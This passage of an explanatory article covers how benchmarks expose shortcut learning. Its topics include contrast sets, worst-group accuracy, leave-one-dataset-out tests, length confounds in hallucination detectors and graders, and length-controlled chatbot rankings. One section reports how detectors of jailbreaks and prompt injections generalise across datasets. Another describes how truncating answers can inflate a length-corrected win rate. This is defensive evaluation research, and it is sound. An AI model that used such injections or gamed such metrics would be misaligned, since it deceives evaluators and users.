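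*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) instead deleted the nouns from MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%, compared with 72% for a version of RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. The first three models therefore seem to depend less than RoBERTa on the clues that survive the deletion. But some of those clues may be legitimate, since the verbs and negations remain.

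### Editing items in pairs

HANS can only detect the rules its designers thought of. A contrast set needs less foresight, because the expert who writes it doesn't have to know which feature the model relies on. The expert edits an existing test item slightly so that the right answer changes, and the model has to get both versions right. If the model relies on a feature that the edit left alone, it will give both versions the same answer, so it must get one wrong.

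*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made such edits for ten datasets. One dataset asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and an edit might change "two dogs" to "three dogs" or replace one of the photographs. Another tests grammatical analysis, and one edit changes "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "demanded" instead of "talks".

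Some items have several edited versions. A contrast set C then consists of the original and all its edits, and a model gets credit only if it answers every member correctly. For m contrast sets,

consistency = (1/m) × (number of sets C in which f(x) = y for every item in C)

Gardner and colleagues tested models that were at or near the best of the time:

| Dataset | Task | Edits per set | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
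|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a text | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions requiring counting or arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

(The first two scores for DROP give partial credit.)

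Consistency falls as sets get larger, so these figures aren't comparable across datasets. Random guessing would get both answers right in a quarter of the IMDb pairs, but would get all six right in only about 2% of sets with six yes/no questions. BoolQ's 59.0% is therefore more impressive than it looks beside IMDb's 77.8%.

On IMDb, BERT was wrong on 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. If it never got both reviews in a pair wrong, it would get 78.0% of pairs fully right, and the actual figure is almost the same. So in nearly every failed pair, BERT got one review right and the other wrong. Because the two reviews have opposite correct labels, this means BERT gave both the same label, as a model would if it had missed the edit.

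The edited items might be harder, so Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 items from each of four datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their accuracy on IMDb was only 0.4 points lower on the edited items. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage refers to, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model. Greater difficulty may therefore explain a good part of the model's drop on Quoref but very little of its drop on IMDb.

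Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit. An edit can also add a clue to the correct label, so a model that passes may still be using a shortcut. In one of their IMDb examples, the editor turned a negative review into a positive one by replacing phrases such as "fails miserably" with praise. A program that only counts favourable words could probably label both versions correctly.

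### Splitting a test set by an annotated feature

Writing new items is unnecessary if the test set already contains enough conflicting ones. The designer labels each item for the suspected feature and divides the items into groups, usually by combining the feature with the right answer. For a group g with n(g) items, the group's accuracy is

acc(g) = (1/n(g)) × (number of items in g for which f(x) = y)

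Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these values:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc(g)

The earlier example with long and short texts has four groups: long positives, short positives, long negatives and short negatives. System A, which uses only length, has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and System B has 80%.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a weakness that the average over the conflicting items would hide. BERT averaged 12% on the conflicting half of HANS in 2019, but its worst-group accuracy was 4%. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a training method that uses prior knowledge of the HANS shortcuts reaches 69.8% overall and 38.7% in the worst of the six groups. However, the minimum over many small groups can be low by chance.

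Raising accuracy in the weaker groups can lower the primary metric. Korakakis and colleagues tested GroupDRO, a method that trains a model to do well on its worst group, on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. GroupDRO raised accuracy on the minority group from 63.5% to 69.5% but lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 82.1%. A leaderboard that used only average accuracy would have ranked the GroupDRO model lower.

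In medicine, the cases on which a shortcut fails can be the ones that matter most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on the image. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

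About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive item above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. (If all three figures used the same negative scans, the overall value would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed.) Patients without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

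Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled subgroups and the model does much worse on some of them. A shortcut is only one possible cause. In another of their datasets, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. The same could be true of some lungs without a drain. Splitting results by feature shows where a model fails, but explaining why it fails takes further evidence, such as what happens when the suspected clue is removed.

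*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) combined a split with this kind of removal. Its models predicted whether claims at the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed, fail or end in some other way, such as a postponement. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the tribunal's published decision. Because judges write these decisions after reaching a conclusion, the text can reveal the outcome. Two law PhD students read the 1,128 test claims, and 289 of the claims, about a quarter, were marked by at least one of them as revealing it.

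Most of the standard classifiers scored substantially higher on the marked claims than on the others. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise phrases such as "judgment for claimant". The best classifier scored 62.3 overall on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three outcomes equally, while legal experts given the same input scored about 51. From that comparison alone, a reader might conclude that the classifier was better than the experts at legal prediction.

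Watson and colleagues then had a language model go through the 5,000 three-word phrases that the best classifier used and list those that seemed to reveal the outcome. It listed 200. They ran three tests with this list:

- A classifier trained on only these 200 phrases scored 56.1.
- Deleting the phrases from the test set lowered the original classifier's score from 62.3 to 60.9.
- Deleting them before training gave a score of 61.6.

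The original classifier thus relied somewhat on the phrases, but it could do almost as well without them. The score of 56.1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor agreed with the language model's classification on only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases, and a PhD candidate on 67%. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to be part of the name of a common type of claim, and the type of claim is known before the hearing. The list may also have missed some real giveaways, which the retrained classifier could still have used.

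### Holding out a whole source

Sometimes the shortcut is the dataset an item came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. These include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two that used the same system prompts, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so anything that identifies one of those eleven datasets, such as its formatting, also reveals the right answer.

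His main classifier was a linear model that used the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processed each prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets in every fold, its AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which he trained the classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. The AUROC for the combined predictions was 0.912, a fall of 8.4 points. With three other language models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

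Six datasets had official test sets, which allowed a comparison of accuracy with and without the same source in the training data:

| Dataset | Source in training | Source held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

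(The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the differences are approximate.)

The Enron dataset consists entirely of harmless business emails. When the classifier was trained without them, it wrongly flagged 17.4% of them as malicious, compared with 0.8% before. A company relying on the ordinary test score would therefore have underestimated how often the classifier would flag its harmless emails.

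The combined AUROC hides even larger differences. At the default threshold, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent when that dataset was held out, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A classifier built on a different language model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

It is less clear how much of the fall is due to shortcuts. A second linear classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, so they contain the information a shortcut would need. But when Fomin disabled 14 components of the activations that seemed to act as dataset shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. He therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the fall. Holding out a dataset may also remove the only training examples of a certain kind of attack, which would make the test harder even for a classifier without shortcuts.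 Leave-one-dataset-out testing is therefore more useful for estimating how well a classifier will perform on a new source than for explaining why it performs that way.

### What the designer must know, and what it costs

Building a set like HANS requires the most specific suspicion about the shortcut, because the designer has to state a rule precisely enough to write sentences that break it. Once the templates exist, generating more items takes almost no effort. McCoy and colleagues also ran a cheap human check, paying 200 crowd workers $2 each, though they excluded 105 of them for failing control questions. Automatic rewriting does not easily replace templates. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a rewriter instructed to change features such as word overlap produced HANS-style conflicting pairs in at most 2.1% of its accepted rewrites.

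The designer of a contrast set has to know which distinctions matter to the task, but doesn't have to name a shortcut. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the dataset's creators write the edits, and that they not check each one against a model, since checking would tailor the set to that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes each, and at that rate 1,000 edits take 17 to 50 hours. Edits to the grammar dataset took about 15 minutes each.

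A split requires a named feature, a label for that feature on every test item, and enough conflicting items in the existing data. The tribunal annotators needed about a minute and a half per claim, or roughly 28 hours each. If the feature is unknown, experts can list plausible subgroups in advance or look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did.

Clustering can reduce this work. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by their representation in the model, 84% of the images in a low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. But the same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for exposing such subgroups when the records that would define them are missing.

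For each item, leave-one-dataset-out testing needs only a record of its source, which usually takes no extra work to get. The designer must also have several sources and know which are independent, because datasets built in similar ways make the gap look smaller than it would be in use. The main burden is training a new model for each source. Fomin's linear classifiers took minutes each, but repeating a compute-heavy fine-tuning run 17 times could be impractical.

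## How can a benchmark tell whether a classifier is relying on length?

Length often correlates with the label for reasons unrelated to the task. The correlation can come from how the texts were collected. Haroon's study of Urdu fake news reports that in WELFake, a collection of 63,121 English news articles, the fake articles average 893 words and the real ones 679. It can also come from how people write the texts. In SNLI, entailed sentences tend to be short and neutral ones long. A language model may write longer answers when its uncertainty is high. Some automatic graders also create the correlation by marking correct answers wrong for being long.

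There are five common checks, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Compare the lengths of the positive and negative texts.
2. Score a baseline that sees only the length.
3. Score the classifier within bands of similar length.
4. Match each positive text with a negative text of the same length.
5. Test the classifier on data in which length carries no signal.

### Length statistics and the length-only baseline

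Average lengths by class are very easy to compute, and Haroon recommends that every new dataset report them. But a few very long texts can produce a large difference in averages. In his main Urdu collection, the mean article length is 96 tokens but the median is only 39, and one article in twenty is longer than 545 tokens. The class averages therefore don't show how often a fake article is longer than a genuine one.

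A length-only baseline reveals whether a classifier is relying on length. It is a partial-input baseline whose only input is the length of the text. The simplest version uses the word count as the score, so its AUROC is the probability that a random positive text is longer than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If positives tend to be shorter, the score is minus the word count.

The baseline shows how high a classifier could score using length alone. It doesn't show how another classifier reached its score, because two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.85 may be right about different texts.

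### AUROC within length bands

To see what a classifier can do without length, we can compare only texts of similar length. Sort the test set into length bands. For a band b, let n₊(b) be the number of positive texts, n₋(b) the number of negative texts, and s(i) the classifier's score for text i. Then

AUROC(b) = P(s(i) > s(j)) + ½ P(s(i) = s(j))

where i is a random positive text and j a random negative text, both from band b. The bands combine into one figure, in which each band counts according to its number of positive-negative pairs:

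within-band AUROC = Σ n₊(b) n₋(b) AUROC(b) / Σ n₊(b) n₋(b)

The earlier example had 500 positive texts, of which 425 are long, and 500 negative texts, of which 425 are short. System A uses only length, and System B ignores length and is right 80% of the time (here, for both labels). Suppose a new System C ranks every long text above every short one, and uses B's answers only to order texts of the same length. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 positive-negative pairs:

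| Pairs | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long positive, short negative | 180,625 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Short positive, long negative | 5,625 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Same length band | 63,750 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All pairs | 250,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A has an overall AUROC of 0.85, but it gives every text in a band the same score, so its within-band AUROC is 0.50. C scores far higher than B overall, but the two are equal within bands, so C's whole lead comes from length. A good within-band score doesn't prove that a classifier ignores length. C has one, but the difference of 0.13 between its overall and within-band AUROCs shows that it uses length. Such a difference can also come from something else that varies with length, such as topic.

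Texts within a band of 50 to 100 words can still vary enough in length for a classifier to rely on it. If the length-only baseline's within-band AUROC is clearly above 0.5, the bands are too wide.

Narrow bands contain few texts, so an unweighted average of their scores is risky. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, shows this problem with groups defined by model and subject area. Across all 600 answers, the Self-Evaluation method has an AUROC of 0.688 and Self-Consistency has 0.638. When every group counts equally, Self-Consistency leads by 0.686 to 0.627, partly because it scores 0.932 in one group with only five positive answers. Weighting by the number of pairs, as in the formula above, limits the influence of such groups.

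### Matched pairs and data without a length signal

Matching removes the remaining differences in length within bands. The designer pairs each positive text with a negative text of exactly the same length and counts how often the positive scores higher. In the example, only 75 of the 425 long positives can be paired with a long negative, and only 75 of the 425 short negatives can be paired with a short positive. The matched set therefore has 300 texts, on which A's accuracy is 50% and B's is 80%.

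Matching discards 700 of the 1,000 texts here. Designers who produce their own texts can avoid this loss by making both texts in each pair the same length. If the two texts are a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the pair also controls for topic.

All these checks use texts from the original source, so they can miss other shortcuts in that source. The strongest check is to test on new data in which length doesn't predict the label, because a length rule has to fail there. However, new data usually differ in other ways, so a low score doesn't show that length was the cause.

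### Detecting false statements by language models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is false. The primary metric is usually AUROC, as in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors that reports compute use separately.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors with three length-only baselines. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered questions from three datasets after seeing five examples. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer was correct.

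| Method | What it measures | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across sampled answers | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| LN-Entropy | Uncertainty across sampled answers, adjusted for length | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | How much the model's internal states vary across answers | 0.747 | 0.694 |
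| eRank | The effective number of dimensions in the internal states | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length | Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length | Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length variation | Standard deviation of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

(The scores are AUROC, averaged over the three datasets.)

Mean length beats four of the five detectors on Mistral, and length variation beats two of them on Llama. This is a poor result for detectors that need access to a model's internal states. But none of the three length baselines performs well on both models, so picking the best one for each model overstates how well length performs. Semantic entropy has a higher average than all three baselines on both models.

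It is also debatable whether length variation is a shortcut. A model that doesn't know the answer may give several different ones, and different answers tend to differ in length. The baseline may therefore crudely measure the same uncertainty that semantic entropy is meant to capture.

Some of the detectors' scores correlate strongly with length. Eigenscore's correlation is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues suggest that such detectors may mainly be measuring length. The correlations are a good reason to suspect this, but even a score with a correlation of 0.89 could contain other useful information. Its AUROC within length bands would show whether it does.

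In another experiment, they used the prompt to change the length of the answers. When they asked for concise answers, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones (65.7 against 29.5). When they asked for long answers, the averages were nearly the same (197.1 and 196.9). A detector that relies on length would therefore lose most of its ability when users asked for detail. Janiak and colleagues suggest that one reason for the original difference is that the model follows an instruction to be brief more reliably when it is confident.

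Accuracy also fell from 69.7% with the concise prompt to 60.4% with the long one, which the paper presents as evidence that length contributes to hallucination. A longer answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so length could help predict errors in practice, but it wouldn't identify which of two equally long answers is false.

Length is also informative when questions include images. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) found that response length alone detected false statements about images reasonably well, and advises detector designers to account for length.

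### When the grader is sensitive to length

Many earlier studies didn't use a language model to judge the answers. They used ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the longest shared sequence has m words, the usual version of the score is

ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/(6 + 1) = 0.29. The rule therefore counts a correct answer as a hallucination only because it is longer.

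Janiak and colleagues compared both graders with human judgements of 200 answers. The language-model judge scored 0.72 on Cohen's kappa and ROUGE scored 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

Switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered the scores of many detectors, this time on answers that the models gave without seeing examples. The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the new score. As a share of the old score, the drop is 31%. Because chance is 0.5 on this scale, a more natural measure than either percentage is the part of the score above chance, which fell by about three quarters, from 0.352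 to 0.084.

The ranking of detectors also changed on Llama, where eRank fell from first of six under ROUGE to fourth under the judge, while semantic entropy rose from third to first. Length probably doesn't explain all of these changes, since ROUGE also rejects right answers that use different words from the reference. But length alone can raise the scores. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

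Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain mathematically how a flawed grader can change a ranking. They first consider a grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share graded wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

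measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. Every score's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the ranking stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1.

The ranking can change if the same feature affects both the grader's mistakes and the detector's scores. Suppose that 500 answers are right and 500 are wrong, and that half of each group are long. Length then says nothing about correctness, and a length-only detector has a true AUROC of 0.50. Now suppose that the grader makes one kind of mistake, which is to mark 100 of the 250 long right answers as wrong:

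| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Graded right | 150 | 250 |
| Graded wrong | 350 | 250 |

Long answers now make up 58% of those graded wrong and 38% of those graded right, so the length-only detector gets a measured AUROC of 0.60. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.60 gets a measured AUROC of 0.58, because the formula for unrelated mistakes applies to it. The length-only detector therefore ranks above a useful detector, even though it is useless. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, because the error is systematic.

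Some detectors are sensitive to length by construction. One in the study multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for 5 tokens and 0.12 for 20, though the model was equally sure of each token. A detector can also learn the grader's length bias from its training labels. When Santilli and colleagues trained a detector on ROUGE-based labels, its scores had a rank correlation with length of about 0.7 in absolute value. With labels from a language-model judge, the correlation was about zero.

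Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, with seven kinds of grader. Length-only baselines were competitive when the grader used shared words or similar text representations, but came last under language-model judges. This seems to contradict Janiak and colleagues, whose length baselines did well under such a judge. The prompts may explain the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the length of the resulting answers barely correlated with the judge's verdict. A length-only baseline therefore has to be rerun for each new set of answers, even if the questions stay the same.

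Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges because, on 450 answers, the judges agreed best with human annotators. They also advise checking a judge against human annotators before using it on a new task. Judges can also have a length bias, such as the preference for long answers that affects chatbot rankings.

### Other clues in the text

The baseline method works for other textual clues too. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. Their text-only baseline compares the wording of the answers without using the model's internal states, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of these four datasets.

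Their own detector, DRIFT, which does use internal states, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when they reran it on answers the model had written freely. This drop is better evidence of a shortcut than the similarity between 0.98 and 0.96, since two methods can get similar scores in different ways. Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless flag any method that scores within 0.05 of the baseline as affected by the shortcut. A score that close can warn of a shortcut but doesn't prove that the method uses one.

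The study concludes that flawed datasets explain much of the field's reported progress, but its results on HaluEval give this only limited support. Six methods scored above 0.85, but five were designed for the study. Of the 14 existing methods, 13 scored between 0.43 and 0.58, so those 13 gained little or nothing from having the answers in the prompt.

The results on freely written answers are also hard to interpret. DRIFT and an older detector, SAPLMA, both score 0.91 on HaluBench, one of the two datasets of such answers. The paper describes the text-only baseline as at chance on this kind of data, but its results table lists 0.77 for the baseline on HaluBench, so wording may account for part of the 0.91. On RAGTruth, the other dataset, the text reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method, but the scores in the table range from 0.39 to 0.78.

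Editing the answers can test a detector more directly. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) study detectors that read a model's written reasoning. One test replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, and the other deletes the steps that state the answer. If a detector stops working after either edit, it was relying on the answer instead of the reasoning. Their own detector, TRACT, deliberately uses changes in the length of the reasoning steps, along with hedging and vocabulary. When a detector uses length by design, its AUROC within length bands shows what its other features add.

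### What the Urdu study shows

Haroon's Urdu study found a likely length shortcut, but its checks don't establish how much the model relied on it. Cutting the articles to 50 words lowered the model's F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by only 0.007, and he concludes that length had inflated the original score only slightly.

The cut can't support that conclusion, because some length rules, such as "more than 40 words means fake", give every article the same label before and after it. Cutting all articles to 20 words would have been a much better test. Haroon also reports no length-only baseline, so it is unclear how well a length rule would do on this collection.

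The most striking number in the study is a "macro F1" of 0.005 on the second Urdu collection, where the two kinds of article are about equally long. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and 0.005 cannot be that average. For one class,

F1 = 2 × (correct predictions of the class) / (all predictions of the class + actual members of the class)

The macro F1 of 0.005 given for Haroon's model is probably its F1 for the genuine class alone. The collection has 6,711 fake and 6,677 genuine articles, and the model called 38 articles genuine. If about 17 of those were right, its F1 for the genuine class would be 0.005 and its macro F1 would be about 0.34. A model that called everything fake would have almost the same macro F1, 0.33, because its F1 would be 2 × 6,711 / (13,388 + 6,711) = 0.67 for the fake class and 0 for the genuine class. A macro F1 of 0.005 would mean that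 Haroon's model was wrong about almost every article, but its accuracy was 50.1%.

The correction doesn't change the main finding that the model called nearly every article fake, as a length rule would. Training in the other direction also fits this explanation, since a model trained on the second collection, where length is of little use, reached 77.3% accuracy on the first. The two collections therefore share enough for some of what a model learns to carry over.

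Other results in the same study show that a model can give nearly everything the same label without a length shortcut. A model trained on WELFake did this on ISOT, another English news collection. The model reads only the first 256 tokens of an article, and articles average 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT, so most inputs were probably the same length. All the genuine articles in ISOT come from Reuters, and Haroon points to the publishers' styles as another shortcut.

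He also reports that a model trained to find irony in tweets gave almost all of a set of longer forum posts the same label, and attributes this to length. However, the ironic and ordinary tweets both average about 14 words, so the model had almost no length signal to learn from. (The paper elsewhere says that a technical error prevented this experiment from being completed, so the result is doubtful.)

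To test whether the Urdu model relies on length, researchers could cut the articles in the second collection to about 35 words, the average for genuine articles in the first, and run the trained model on them again. If it relies mainly on length, it should now classify most of them as genuine. If it still classifies them as fake, another cause, such as the difference in topics, is more likely.

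## How do chatbot rankings correct for long answers, and does the correction hold?

Many requests to chatbots have no single right answer, so chatbot rankings often rely on preferences. A judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The judge can be a person or a language model, and both tend to pick the longer answer.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them. AlpacaEval instead uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge. The judge compares each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The original primary metric was the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline's.

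On Arena, models face different opponents, so a plain win rate would depend on who met whom. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = logistic(β(A) − β(B)), where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.4, A should win 60% of their contests. The number in the brackets is the log odds of A winning, which is 0 for an even contest. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable.

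People prefer the longer of two answers 64% of the time on AlpacaEval data, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 78% for Llama-3-70B, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). These figures don't prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. But *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, also report that language-model judges put style above factuality and safety.

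### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's preferences. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x,

P(judge prefers m) = logistic([θ(m) − θ(b)] + φ(m) × tanh(d/σ) + [ψ(m) − ψ(b)] × γ(x))

The three terms are:

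- **Model:** θ(m) − θ(b) is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- **Length:** d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less and less. The coefficient φ(m) measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for m.
- **Instruction:** γ(x) is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ(m) − ψ(b) measures how much m's chances depend on it.

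Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once, from all the models together. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic([θ(m) − θ(b)] + [ψ(m) − ψ(b)] × γ(x))

The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

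For a simple example without the instruction term, suppose a model's answers are 100 words longer than the baseline's on half the instructions and 500 words longer on the other half. The standard deviation of the length differences is then 200 words.

| Extra words | tanh(d/σ) | Win rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | tanh(0.5) = 0.46 | 50% | 0 |
| 500 | tanh(2.5) = 0.99 | 60% | 0.41 |

The model's raw win rate against the baseline is 55%. The fit has to satisfy θ + 0.46φ = 0 and θ + 0.99φ = 0.41, where θ is the whole model term and φ is the length coefficient, so φ = 0.77 and θ = −0.36. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to logistic(−0.36), or 41%, so the model now loses to the baseline it seemed to beat.

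All of the model's answers in this example were longer than the baseline's, so the 41% is an extrapolation. Comparing texts within length bands, as in the tests for classifiers, would have given no result because there were no answers of matching length to compare. The regression gives a result, but it depends on the assumed shape of the length effect.

### Telling a model to be brief or verbose

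To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran several models three times: once as usual, once prompted to give as much detail as possible, and once prompted to be concise.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose | Verbose − concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 10.9 |
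| Mixtral 8x7B | Controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Controlled | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

One sentence in the prompt could therefore move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. The corrected win rate moved by 10 points. The correction also reduced the standard deviation across the three prompts from about 25% to 10% of the average score.

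The correction worked less well for some models. The difference between GPT-4's verbose and concise scores fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's rose from 5.4 to 6.2. Measuring in points makes the correction look weaker, because low win rates leave little room for differences. In log odds, the difference shrank by 78% for GPT-4 Turbo and by 42% for both GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model that tries to be concise can leave out something useful.

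The correction also changed the ranking. GPT-4's answers averaged 1,140 in length, against the baseline's 2,049, and it rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with longer answers than the baseline's fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

They also compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena on 38 models. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two rankings order the same models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the length correction. The p-value for this improvement is 0.07, so it could be due to chance. A more basic limit is that Arena's voters like long answers too, so agreement with them can't show that a ranking is free of length bias. If the improvement is real, it suggests that AlpacaEval's judge gave length more weight than people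 did.

### Cutting answers short on purpose

A developer who knows the formula can try to exploit it by cutting every answer to a few characters, except the very good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses whenever its answer is short and wins when the lengths match. The regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

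Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes losses to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and barely affected entries that had not been manipulated.

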